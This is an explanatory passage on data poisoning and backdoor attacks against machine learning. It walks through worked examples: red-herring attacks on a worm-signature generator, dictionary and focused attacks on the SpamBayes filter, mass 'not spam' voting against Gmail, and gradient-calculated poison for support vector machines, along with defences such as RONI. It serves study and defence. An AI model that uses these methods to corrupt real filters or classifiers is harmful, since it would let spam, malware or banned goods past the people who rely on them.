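# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on machine learning, from support vector machines to federated learning

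## How models are trained and where an attacker can interfere

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker wants. The attack may make the model generally inaccurate, or it may plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker or a phrase. Data poisoning is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and the first backdoors in neural networks in 2017.

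### A small classifier

Suppose an online marketplace bans the sale of knives and wants a classifier, which is software that assigns inputs to classes, to sort listing photos into "knife" and "other". The developers gather 50,000 photos, and staff attach the right answer, called a label, to each. The photos and their labels make up the training set.

The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A real image classifier is usually a neural network with millions of weights, but one is enough to show the principle. Let x measure how much blade-like edge a photo contains, from 0 for a cushion to 1 for a clear picture of a knife. The model computes the score w·x and outputs "knife" if the score is at least 0.5. The label y is 1 for "knife" and 0 for "other". The loss measures how wrong the score is, and a common choice is the squared error, (w·x − y)². Training searches for the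 weights that minimize the total loss over the training set.

If w starts at 0.2, a knife photo scores 0.2, with a loss of 0.64. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with w, is 2(w·x − y)·x. Here it is −1.6, so a larger w would reduce the loss. A gradient step moves w slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 0.36 and the loss on this photo drops to 0.41. Training repeats such steps, usually on small batches of photos, until w settles near 1.

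If an attacker gives the same photo the false label "other", the gradient at the starting point becomes +0.4 and the step lowers w to 0.16. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes a false label from a true one. This is the crudest form of poisoning, and a handful of false labels among 50,000 photos would do little harm because the correctly labeled photos would keep pushing w back up.

Developers hold some labelled photos, called the validation set, out of training and use them to check how well the model handles images it was not trained on. Many teams keep a further batch, the test set, for a final check, but for present purposes the two work alike. Fine-tuning means taking an already trained model, often one trained on millions of general pictures, and continuing to train it on a smaller set of one's own. A marketplace would probably build its knife filter this way, since it costs much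 less than training a model from scratch.

### Who can tamper, from collection to download

An attacker can first interfere when the data is collected. Sellers supply the photos, so anyone who opens an account can supply poisoned ones. The risk is greater if the filter keeps retraining on new listings, because the attacker can watch the results and try again. The documented incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list are all of this kind. Users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, within 24 hours of its release in 2016. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that shares malware samples, so that its classifier would mislabel the whole family. Vassilev and colleagues nonetheless consider poisoning difficult in practice, because the attacker needs control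 over the training process. That seems right for a company that trains once on its own records, but much less so for one that trains on whatever the public uploads.

At the labelling stage, a bribed contractor can flip labels without altering the photos. A seller controls the photo but not the label that staff will give it. Similarly, malware detectors are often trained on files that anyone can submit, with labels supplied by antivirus signatures or some other outside method. An attacker who can't control the labels needs a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example carries a label that a human checker would accept.

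Whoever runs the training controls both the code and the weights. If the marketplace rents this service from a cloud company, a dishonest employee there could alter the training program, one of its open-source libraries, or even its random number generator. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that lowers accuracy on chosen classes by manipulating only the randomness in training. Searching the training set would not reveal it, because every photo and label is genuine. In federated learning, where many devices compute updates on their own data and a server combines them, each participant has a small share of this control. Submitting a manipulated update is called model poisoning.

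When the marketplace fine-tunes an existing model, an attack can come from that model's supplier as well as through the marketplace's own data. Researchers have built backdoors that survive when the customer retrains the last few layers of a network on clean pictures. Fine-tuning also uses a smaller dataset, which gives each poisoned example more weight. Fifty poisoned photos are 0.1% of a set of 50,000 but 5% of a set of 1,000.

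The last stage is distribution. A finished model is a file, and an attacker who can replace that file on a download page does not need access to any earlier stage. One known attack works out a trigger from the weights of a finished network, then retrains the network on outside data that contains the trigger. Careful data collection and labelling do not prevent such attacks.

### Three axes, and the current vocabulary

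The usual way of classifying these attacks comes from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006). The paper uses the example of an intrusion detector, software that classifies network traffic as normal or hostile, and describes each attack along three axes.

The first axis is influence. A causative attack changes the training process through the training data, while an exploratory attack doesn't affect training and instead probes the learner for information or existing mistakes. The second axis is the kind of security violation. An integrity attack gets hostile inputs classified as normal, while an availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes useless and an administrator may switch it off. The third axis, specificity, is a continuous scale from targeted attacks, which focus on one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate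 attacks, which seek any error of a given type.

The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, the latest final version, classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most of the older scheme carries over, though the categories don't match one to one.

| Attack on the knife filter | Barreno and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
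| A seller plants training photos so that one particular listing passes | Causative, integrity, targeted | Integrity violation: targeted poisoning |
| A seller plants a backdoor so that any knife beside a yellow sticker passes | Causative, integrity, partway along the specificity scale | Integrity violation: backdoor poisoning |
| A vandal adds false labels until staff switch the filter off | Causative, availability, indiscriminate | Availability breakdown: data poisoning |
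| A rival gets one shop's spoons rejected | Causative, availability, targeted | No class of its own; targeted poisoning is closest |
| A seller retakes a photo until the finished filter lets the knife through | Exploratory, integrity | Integrity violation: evasion |
| A competitor queries the filter in order to copy it | Exploratory | Privacy compromise: model extraction |

The meaning of "targeted" has changed since 2006, when it could describe an attack on availability, such as one that shuts out a single user. In current usage, an availability attack degrades the model in general, and a targeted attack changes its output only on particular inputs. The 2006 axes also don't fit backdoor attacks well. Vassilev and colleagues identify these as the only class of attack that requires control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, since the attacker has to plant the trigger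 and later present it.

The vocabulary may change again. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft of the next edition open for comment until 18 December 2026, keeps the same broad hierarchy. Its new material covers attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions as well as giving answers (NIST, 2026).

### Adversarial examples are a different attack

Adversarial examples, in the fifth row of the table, are easy to confuse with poisoning. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an honestly trained model misclassifies it. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers and face recognition with printed spectacle frames. Real attackers seem to use simpler methods. Researchers studying a commercial phishing-page detector examined 4,600 samples that it had marked as uncertain and found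 100 adversarial examples, made with techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

In the toy model, a seller who photographs a knife against busy cloth so that x falls below 0.5 has made an adversarial example. The weight w is still the one that untampered training produced, whereas a poisoner changes w. Retraining on clean data removes a backdoor that came in through the data, but a seller can still fool the retrained model with busy cloth.

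An attack on an unpoisoned model can look the same from outside as a backdoor. Researchers find "universal" perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on most images when someone adds them, in models that nobody has tampered with. So a sticker that reliably fools a classifier does not by itself prove that anyone poisoned the classifier.

### What a validation set misses

Most experiments on poisoning are described by three numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, so 250 photos out of 50,000 is 0.5%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker wants. If the model classifies 990 of 1,000 knife photos with the sticker as "other", the rate is 99%. This rate needs a baseline, because an unpoisoned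 model also misses some knives. If an unpoisoned model misses 5% of the same 1,000 photos, the attack accounts for 94 percentage points.

Adding a second weight, v, for the sticker to the toy model shows how a model can have both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. The score becomes w·x + v·s, where s is 1 if the picture contains the sticker and 0 otherwise. The attacker contributes knife photos with stickers, labelled "other", and gradient steps on these photos lower both weights. Clean knife photos without the sticker raise w back to 1 but don't change v, because its gradient, 2(score − y)·s, is zero when s is 0. If no clean photo contains the sticker, training can settle at w = 1 and v = −1. A plain knife then scores 1, a knife with a sticker scores 0, and the loss is zero on every clean and poisoned photo in the set. Real networks have no single weight reserved for stickers,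 but they have ample capacity to learn this kind of exception.

If developers test a realistic version of the filter on 10,000 clean photos, a model without the backdoor gets 9,500 right, or 95%. The backdoored model can also score 95%, even if it fails on every image that contains the trigger, because the test includes none of those images. In the toy formula, v is multiplied by zero for every test photo, so its value cannot change any answer.

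A few stray triggered images in the test set would hardly help reveal the backdoor. Twenty among the 10,000 photos would lower the score by at most 0.2 percentage points, and a 95% score already varies by about that much depending on which photos happen to be chosen. A validation set drawn from the same contaminated collection is even worse. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it would contain about 50 triggered knives falsely labeled "other", and the backdoored model's matching predictions would be scored as correct.

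Availability attacks reduce ordinary accuracy, so Vassilev and colleagues expect routine monitoring to catch most of them, though possibly only after the model has been damaged. Barreno and colleagues, who described their defences as speculative, had suggested a special test set of known intrusions, variants of them and random points nearby. Such a test could show that a filter has stopped recognising familiar knives, but to find a backdoor triggered by a sticker, the tester would have to think of including the sticker.

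### The threat model

Whether an attack or a defence works depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, controls and wants. Attacks are usually classed by the attacker's knowledge, from white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the training data and the model's design, to black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's outputs. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they test a defence against the worst case. An adaptive attack also takes the defence into account. In research on adversarial examples, one team circumvented 13 published defences by designing attacks against each of them.

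The amount of poison an attack needs can vary widely with the goal. Barreno and colleagues calculated it for a simple detector, which accepts anything within a fixed radius of the average of its past data and retrains only on what it has accepted. An all-knowing attacker places points at the edge of the accepted region nearest the goal, which pulls the centre that way. Each point moves the centre less than the one before, because the average covers more data. If the detector starts with N honest points and receives no more, moving its centre by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) attack points. For N = 1,000, that is about 1,700 points for one radius and 6,400 for two. Even the shorter move requires 63% of the training data to be poison. A backdoor can need far less, because it leaves the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged and there may be no honest data that contradicts it.

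These are the questions to put to each attack and defence from here on:

- What does the attacker control: examples, labels, code, weights or updates? For a backdoor, can the attacker also get the trigger into the input later?
- What does the attacker know about the data, the model and any defence?
- How much poison does the attack need, as a share of the training data and as a plain count?
- How did the researchers measure success: on which inputs, against what baseline, and, for a defence, against an attacker who knew about it?

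## Worm signatures and spam filters, 1993 to 2008

### How much poison any learner can withstand

Barreno and colleagues' estimate of 63% poison applies to one simple detector, but an older result covers almost every learner. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how much poison a learning algorithm can tolerate given unlimited data and computing time. In their model, the learner requests examples one by one, and each request has a fixed probability of going to an adversary. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution of honest examples and the learner's internal state, and can return anything.

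This adversary does not choose which requests to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, contrast this "malicious noise" with "nasty noise", where the adversary also chooses which examples to corrupt. A spammer who can only add emails to a pool is closer to the malicious noise model, while a bribed labeller who can search the whole pool is closer to nasty noise.

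Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below e on both classes if a share of e/(1+e) or more of the training examples is malicious. For e = 1%, the limit is 0.01/1.01, or 0.99%, so about 99 malicious examples in 10,000 rule out any general guarantee of 99% accuracy.

The proof sets up two situations that produce identical training data. Suppose a spam filter receives two rare kinds of email, newsletters and invoices. In the first situation, newsletters are spam and make up 1% of all spam, while invoices are legitimate and make up 1% of legitimate mail. In the second, invoices are spam and newsletters are legitimate, in the same proportions.

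In the first situation, the adversary replaces 0.99% of the spam examples with invoices and 0.99% of the legitimate examples with newsletters. Real newsletters are 1% of the remaining 99.01% of the spam, which also comes to 0.99%. Newsletters and invoices are now equally common among the spam examples, and also among the legitimate ones. The mirror-image attack in the second situation produces the same mixture, so the learner can only guess which situation it is in, and a wrong guess misclassifies 1% of each class. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

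The theorem describes the worst case. It assumes that the honest data follow the distribution least favorable to the learner and that the candidate rules include a pair like the two above, which is a weak condition. Randomly flipped labels are much less harmful. For some sets of rules, efficient learners can tolerate any rate of random flips below one half. Learning is also possible with malicious examples if the number of candidate rules is finite. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements on a large enough sample succeeds whenever the malicious share is below e/4. For 1% error, that allows 0.25% poison, although finding that rule may take impractically long.

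### Misleading a worm detector with real worms

Kearns and Li measured error on the distribution the honest examples come from. An attacker who changes the inputs after training can do more damage, even without false labels. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) demonstrated this on Polygraph, a worm detector they had designed.

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine by exploiting a flaw in software such as a web server. Polygraph generates signatures, patterns of bytes that a network filter can use to recognise and block a worm. The worm's author can scramble most of the bytes in each copy, but a few strings must stay the same because the exploit fails without them. Polygraph's simplest learner collects samples of the worm and keeps every string that occurs in all of them. The filter blocks any traffic that contains all of these strings. A handful of samples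 is normally enough to eliminate strings that the samples share only by chance.

In the dropped red herring attack, the attacker puts, say, 400 irrelevant strings into every copy of the worm. Because all the samples contain these strings, the learned signature requires them as well as the necessary ones. The attacker then releases copies with one irrelevant string missing, which the filter lets through until the learner captures one and issues a signature with the remaining 399. The attacker then drops another string, and the cycle can repeat 400 times. The attack works even though every sample in the training pool is a correctly labelled worm.

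Newsome and colleagues estimated the damage with a model that favoured the defender. They assumed that there were one million vulnerable machines, that the learner monitored 1,000 of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion addresses, and that each captured sample instantly produced a new signature on every filter. Until the signature works, the worm infects about one in 1,000 of the remaining vulnerable machines between captured samples. Without the attack, the learner needs five samples, and the worm infects 4,990 machines. With 400 red herrings, it infects 1 − 0.999^400 of the million, or about 330,000.

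That figure comes from a simulation, and the attack works only if the attacker notices when a new signature is released. A variant without this requirement gives each copy of the worm a random selection of the irrelevant strings, and it infects 305,000 machines in the same simulation. The team built the variant into a real exploit for a web server, hiding the strings in 800 bytes of padding that the exploit needed anyway. The signatures missed about as many worms as the theory predicted.

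Polygraph also has a statistical learner that resists red herrings. It scores strings by how much more common they are in worm samples than in normal traffic, and it sets its detection threshold based on false alarms in normal traffic. Strings that never occur in normal traffic don't affect the threshold, so the attacker gains nothing by dropping one from the worm.

The team defeated this learner with strings that do occur in normal traffic. In their correlated outlier attack, the attacker finds strings that appear together in perhaps 5% of legitimate requests and puts a random part of that set into each worm. Legitimate requests containing the whole set can then score higher than the worm itself. Any threshold that stops the worm also blocks those requests, however many samples the learner collects.

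Better labelling would not have prevented either attack. A defender can run each suspicious sample against a monitored server to see whether it takes the server over, but the samples in these attacks are real worms, so they pass that check. Newsome and colleagues recommended using the monitored server instead to find which bytes cause the break-in, so that the learner can ignore the rest. Automatic signature generators were not yet widely deployed, so the attacks exposed a weakness in a design rather than in a working defence. But spam filters were already in everyday use, and the team suggested that the correlated outlier attack would work on them too. For example, spam filled with words typical of job offers might make a filter reject real offers.

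### Turning ordinary words into evidence of spam

Opinion was divided on how serious a threat poisoning posed to spam filters. Paul Graham, an early advocate of statistical filtering, argued in 2002 that spammers would need words especially innocent for each recipient, such as the names of friends, and could not know them. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the published attacks and judged the threat "real, but either impractical or defeatable". In a 2004 experiment, adding common English words to the training spam cut the share of flagged messages that really were spam from 84% to 67%. Graham-Cumming's new attack needed 341,700 extra emails to get 101 spam messages delivered.

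In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did far more damage with about 100 emails. They attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that its owner retrains it regularly on incoming mail, and that the attacker controls the body of an email but not its headers. The attack emails enter the training set correctly labelled as spam. The goal is to make the filter reject legitimate mail. A user who keeps losing messages may switch the filter off and then see all the spam.

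SpamBayes first gives each word w a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

P(w) = Nₕ·Nₛ(w) / (Nₕ·Nₛ(w) + Nₛ·Nₕ(w))

Nₛ and Nₕ are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and Nₛ(w) and Nₕ(w) are the numbers that contain the word. The formula compares how common the word is in each class. Suppose the set has 5,000 emails of each kind, and a word occurs in 1 spam email (0.02%) and 50 legitimate ones (1%). Its score is 0.02/1.02, or about 0.02. After the filter trains on 100 attack emails containing the word, the word occurs in 101 of 5,100 spam emails (1.98%), and its score rises to 1.98/2.98, or about 0.66.

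The attack has less effect on words that are common in both classes. The spam score of a word that appears in 200 spam and 2,000 legitimate emails would rise only from 0.09 to 0.13. The most vulnerable words are the personal and professional ones that Graham had expected to protect the recipient. These words almost never occur in spam, and a few attack emails can outnumber their past uses.

Before using a score, SpamBayes pulls it towards a default value x, most strongly for rare words:

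f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, and s sets the weight of the default. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the score of the word in the example still rises from 0.03 to 0.66.

To classify an email, the filter takes up to 150 words with scores furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent pieces of evidence:

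I = (1 + H − S)/2, where H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ log f(w))

Here χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with twice as many degrees of freedom as there are words, and S is H with f(w) replaced by 1 − f(w). When all the words look legitimate, H is near 0, S is near 1 and the message score I is near 0. By default the filter labels an email legitimate if its score is up to 0.15, "unsure" up to 0.9 and spam above that. If an email were judged on ten words like the one in the example, its score would rise from almost 0 to about 0.8, which is "unsure". Nelson and colleagues considered this nearly as bad as a spam label, since the user either has to search a second folder or gets no help from the filter.

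### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Each word's score is independent of the others, and raising a word's score never lowers the message score. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include as many words as possible in the attack emails. The dictionary attack uses an English dictionary of 98,568 words, or the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. The Usenet list works better because it includes slang and common misspellings.

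Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of spam and real corporate email, using training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. The Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when 101 attack emails made up 1% of the training set. An idealised attack containing every possible word soon made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam.

That is much worse than the minimum set by Kearns and Li. Their theorem shows that no learner can guarantee an error below about 1% when 1% of the training data is poisoned, and a particular learner may do worse. SpamBayes adds up word counts without limiting the influence of one strange email.

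The 1% figure also understates the amount of poison, as the researchers acknowledged. With 204 attack emails, 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens (words and similar units) as the original training set, and the dictionary version contained 7 times as many. In both cases, the attack emails supplied over 86% of the tokens. A limit on message length would presumably have stopped these emails. Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adapt to such checks, but did not test this.

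The focused attack needs much shorter emails because it aims to block one expected message. A contractor might want a client to miss a rival's bid, for example, and send the client spam containing the rival's name, products and staff. The researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and simulated an attacker who guesses each word with a fixed probability. With 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper gives the 300 emails as 16% of the inbox, but they are 6%.)

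The attack's success rate with fewer emails is less clear. Nelson and colleagues reported that the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time when the attacker sent 100 emails and guessed half the words. Barreno (2008) reran the experiment with a somewhat different set-up in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, a thesis on the same project, and reported a rate of nearly 100%. Barreno did not explain the difference.

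An attacker may not have to guess which words the targeted emails will contain. Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz (2017), in *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, took words from the standard email templates of Helios, an online voting system, and used them to poison Bogofilter, a spam filter with a similar learning method. Bogofilter then suppressed genuine Helios emails, which in a real election could keep chosen voters from learning that they could vote. This laboratory feasibility test assumed that the victim marks every attack email as spam.

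### Testing each email before training on it

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests how each new email affects the filter before accepting it for training. RONI draws 20 emails for training and 50 for validation from the existing pool. It trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new email, then compares their mistakes on the validation emails. After five such trials, it rejects the new email if adding it made the filter clearly worse on average.

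The researchers tried this on 120 ordinary spam emails and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each variant. Adding a dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the validation set. Adding an ordinary spam email reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between the two figures identified every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam.

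RONI works here because a dictionary email contains most of the words in any legitimate message, so the damage shows up whichever messages are in the validation set. The tiny training sets amplify the effect, since one email among 21 is nearly 5% of the data. An adaptive attacker might split the dictionary among many emails to reduce the impact of each. With a tenth of the words in each email, the attacker would need 1,000 emails instead of 100 for every word to appear as often. Nelson and colleagues did not test such an attack, and they described their experiment as preliminary.

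RONI could not distinguish focused attack emails from harmless ones. The focused attack damages the classification of one future message, which is not in the validation set, and the messages in the set may share few of the poisoned words. A defender could add a similar message to the validation set, but would need to know which message the attacker was targeting.

Their second defence, the dynamic threshold defence, keeps the poisoned messages in the training data and changes the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam might still score higher than legitimate mail even when the fixed cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.9 no longer work. The defence trains a filter on half the data, scores the other half and sets new cut-offs from the results. In a preliminary test, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate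 amount as unsure. But even with 1% of the training data poisoned, it also marked almost all the spam as unsure. Users would still have to sort through that spam by hand, so the attack would still have largely succeeded.

### Attempts on working filters

Spammers who attack large email services have instead manipulated the training labels to get their spam delivered. Big providers let users report mistakes, and a "not spam" report can turn a spam message into a training example of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues had excluded this possibility from their threat model but noted that it would allow more powerful attacks.

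Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of data from a large webmail provider in *Spam or ham?* (2011) and found that spammers were using bots to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. These votes let the sending addresses stay in use for longer. By looking for clusters of accounts, the researchers identified 1.1 million potentially compromised ones, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

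Gmail faced the same kind of attack. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), a Google security researcher, reported at least four large-scale attempts to skew its classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Spammer groups marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Bursztein gave no figures for how far these attempts moved the filter. Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so it did not depend on a single learner.

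Bursztein recommended limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, and comparing each new model with the old one on the same traffic before releasing it. Bursztein also recommended keeping a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that every new model must classify accurately. Testing against this dataset resembles RONI, but it checks a whole model at once and so avoids retraining for every email. Like RONI, it would probably miss an attack on a single message. Limiting each user's share is a sensible precaution against a few prolific accounts, but it would do much less against spammers who control as many accounts as Ramachandran and colleagues found.

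## Poisoning a support vector machine, and filtering out the poison

The attacks on SpamBayes exploited its word-scoring formula, which lets an attacker raise each word's score separately. In many other learners, one training example can affect every weight at once, so the most damaging example is harder to guess. In 2012, researchers showed that an attacker can calculate it for a support vector machine (SVM), using the same kind of gradient steps that train models. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) lists SVMs among the most popular classifiers for malware detection, intrusion detection and spam filtering.

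### How a support vector machine draws its boundary

An SVM separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It takes an input x, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and computes the score f(x) = w·x + b, then outputs +1 if the score is at least zero and −1 otherwise. The points with a score of zero form the boundary, which is a straight line if x has two components and a flat surface if it has more. Many boundaries may separate the training examples. The SVM chooses the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example.

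Real classes usually overlap, so the standard version allows examples to lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, but penalizes them using the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the label. An example with y·f(x) = 2 has zero loss. One with 0.4 is on the correct side but inside the margin, and has a loss of 0.6. One with −1 is on the wrong side and has a loss of 2. Training minimizes ½‖w‖² plus a constant C times the sum of the hinge losses. Smaller weights mean a wider margin, and C sets how heavily violations of the margin are penalized. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall.

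In the solution, w is a weighted sum of the training examples, Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with every αᵢ between 0 and C. Examples well outside the margin have α = 0, and deleting them would not change the solution. The others, which lie on the margin or violate it, are the support vectors. A poisoned example therefore affects the solution only if it becomes a support vector.

The SVM can also draw curved boundaries. Its score depends on the training examples only through the products xᵢ·x, and a designer can replace these with another measure of similarity, called a kernel, K(xᵢ, x). The score is then Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b.

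### Calculating where to put the poison

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) considered an attacker who adds one example, xₚ, to the training set. The attacker first copies an example from one class and gives it the other class's label, for instance by labelling a handwritten 7 as "1". The attacker then changes the copy's pixels but not its label.

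To measure the damage, the attacker retrains the SVM with the extra example and adds up the hinge losses on a separate validation set of correctly labelled examples:

L(xₚ) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ·f(xₖ))

The poisoned example affects the right-hand side only through f, which is trained on it. The attacker uses the hinge loss rather than the number of errors because the number of errors changes only in jumps, so it often doesn't indicate which way to move the example.

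The attacker next needs the gradient of L with respect to the pixels of xₚ. The attacker computes it by differentiating the conditions that any trained SVM must satisfy, which is faster than retraining the SVM once for each of the 784 pixels.

For example, suppose the one-weight knife filter trains on 100 clear knife photos, all with x = 1 and y = 1, and the attacker adds one photo with blade measure c and the false label 0. The total gradient is zero at the best w, so 100(w − 1) + w·c² = 0. This equation must hold as c changes, so differentiating it with respect to c gives (100 + c²)·w′ + 2w·c = 0, where w′ is the rate at which w changes with c. At c = 1, w is 0.99 and w′ is about −0.02. The attacker therefore knows, without retraining the filter, that a larger c would lower w further.

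For an SVM, the conditions are that y·f(x) equals exactly 1 for every example on the margin, and that Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. If xₚ moves slightly, the α values of the margin examples and the offset b must adjust to keep these equations true. Differentiating them gives

Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ·α′ⱼ + Q′ᵢₚ·αₚ + yᵢ·b′ = 0 for each margin example i, and Σⱼ yⱼ·α′ⱼ = 0

where Qᵢⱼ = yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), the sums run over the margin examples, and a prime marks a rate of change as xₚ moves in a given direction. There are as many linear equations as unknowns. Their solution shows how the score of every validation example would change, and so gives the gradient of L.

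The attacker moves xₚ a small step in the direction that increases L most steeply, updates the SVM, recalculates the gradient and repeats until L stops rising. The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while the same examples stay on the margin. The starting point also matters, because if αₚ falls to zero, the poisoned example is no longer a support vector, the gradient vanishes and the search stalls.

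Finding the most damaging poison point is a non-convex problem, even though training an SVM is convex. L can have several peaks, and gradient steps climb the nearest one. They stop at its top, where any small move would reduce the damage, even if another peak is higher. With a linear boundary, L may have no peak, because moving the point farther away can keep increasing the damage. In the knife filter, c = 10 would cut w to 0.5, although no real photo has a blade measure above 1. Biggio and colleagues therefore limited how far the point could move from the rest of the data.

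### One bad digit among 100

They tested the attack on three pairs of digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. Each SVM trained on 100 images, and the attacker used another 500 for validation. In the example runs they reported, a single added image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each search began by flipping the label of a random image, which by itself did much less harm.

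The search made each image look more like the digit in its false label. The bottom of the 7 straightened towards a 1, the lower part of the 9 became rounder like an 8, and the 4 gained a ring of noise resembling a 0. When the attacker added several images one after another, the average error rose steadily with the share of poisoned images, though results varied widely between runs.

One image in 101 is a poisoning rate of about 1%. The damage was far above the minimum that Kearns and Li's theorem sets for that rate, so most of it came from the way SVMs learn. The small training set also matters, since one image would be less than 0.01% of the 13,007 images of 1s and 7s used in later experiments.

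The attack assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the exact training data. Biggio and colleagues conceded that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic, but defended the assumption as a worst case. A real attacker could collect similar data and use it to calculate the poison. They considered the need to control the labels an important practical limitation. Images are an easy case because the attacker can edit the pixels directly. For other data, such as emails or files, the attacker has to find a real example that produces the calculated numbers.

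In a label-flipping attack, the attacker, who might be a bribed labeller, leaves the inputs unchanged and searches for the labels whose reversal would do the most harm. Trying every combination is infeasible, so Paudice and colleagues used a method that approximates the best choice. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that this method multiplied the error by 6.0 on MNIST, 4.5 on a spam dataset and 2.8 on a breast cancer dataset. This attacker, too, knew the training data and the algorithm.

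### From one learner to many

The 2012 attack is a case of a more general two-level problem:

choose the poison P to maximize L(V, w\*), where w\* is the w that minimizes L(T ∪ P, w)

Here T is the clean training set, V is the validation set and L(D, w) is the loss of a model with weights w on data D. The learner solves the inner problem and the attacker solves the outer one. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower makes its best response. The attacker is the leader and has to predict how the learner will respond to the poison.

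Differentiating the training conditions requires the learner to reach an exact optimum, but developers often stop training a neural network well before that. The calculation also takes a lot of computation. In its basic form, it uses a table with one entry for every pair of weights, or about 200 billion entries for a network with 450,000 weights.

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) avoids both problems by treating training as a fixed number of gradient steps. Each step is a simple formula, so the attacker can trace a pixel's effect through all of them. Storing the weights after every step would take too much memory, so the method starts from the final weights and runs the training steps in reverse, recovering the earlier weights as it needs them.

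The first attacks targeted a spam filter and a ransomware detector, each trained on 100 examples. With 15% poison, the spam error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a neural network with ten hidden units. Poison calculated for one linear classifier worked about as well on the other and noticeably harmed the small network. Poison calculated for the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers.

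The attack only slightly raised the error of a larger network, a convolutional one (the usual type for images) with more than 450,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 1,000 images of three digits and used ten poisoned images. In the same set-up, ten images aimed at a linear classifier raised its error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. This was a small proof of concept with 1% poison, and the researchers called for a more thorough study.

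Such attacks were difficult partly because they calculated poisoned points one at a time. Lu and colleagues instead trained a second network to produce tens of thousands of them together, and reported a much stronger attack that ran at least ten times faster. A year later, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) still described existing attacks of this kind as relatively ineffective against modern architectures. It found that an attacker can push a model to certain chosen weights only if the amount of poison exceeds a threshold, and showed how to compute that threshold. Making a deep network generally inaccurate therefore seems to take far more poison than misleading a small SVM. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) adds that a customer who outsources training would catch most such attacks when validating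 the model.

### Filtering out distant points

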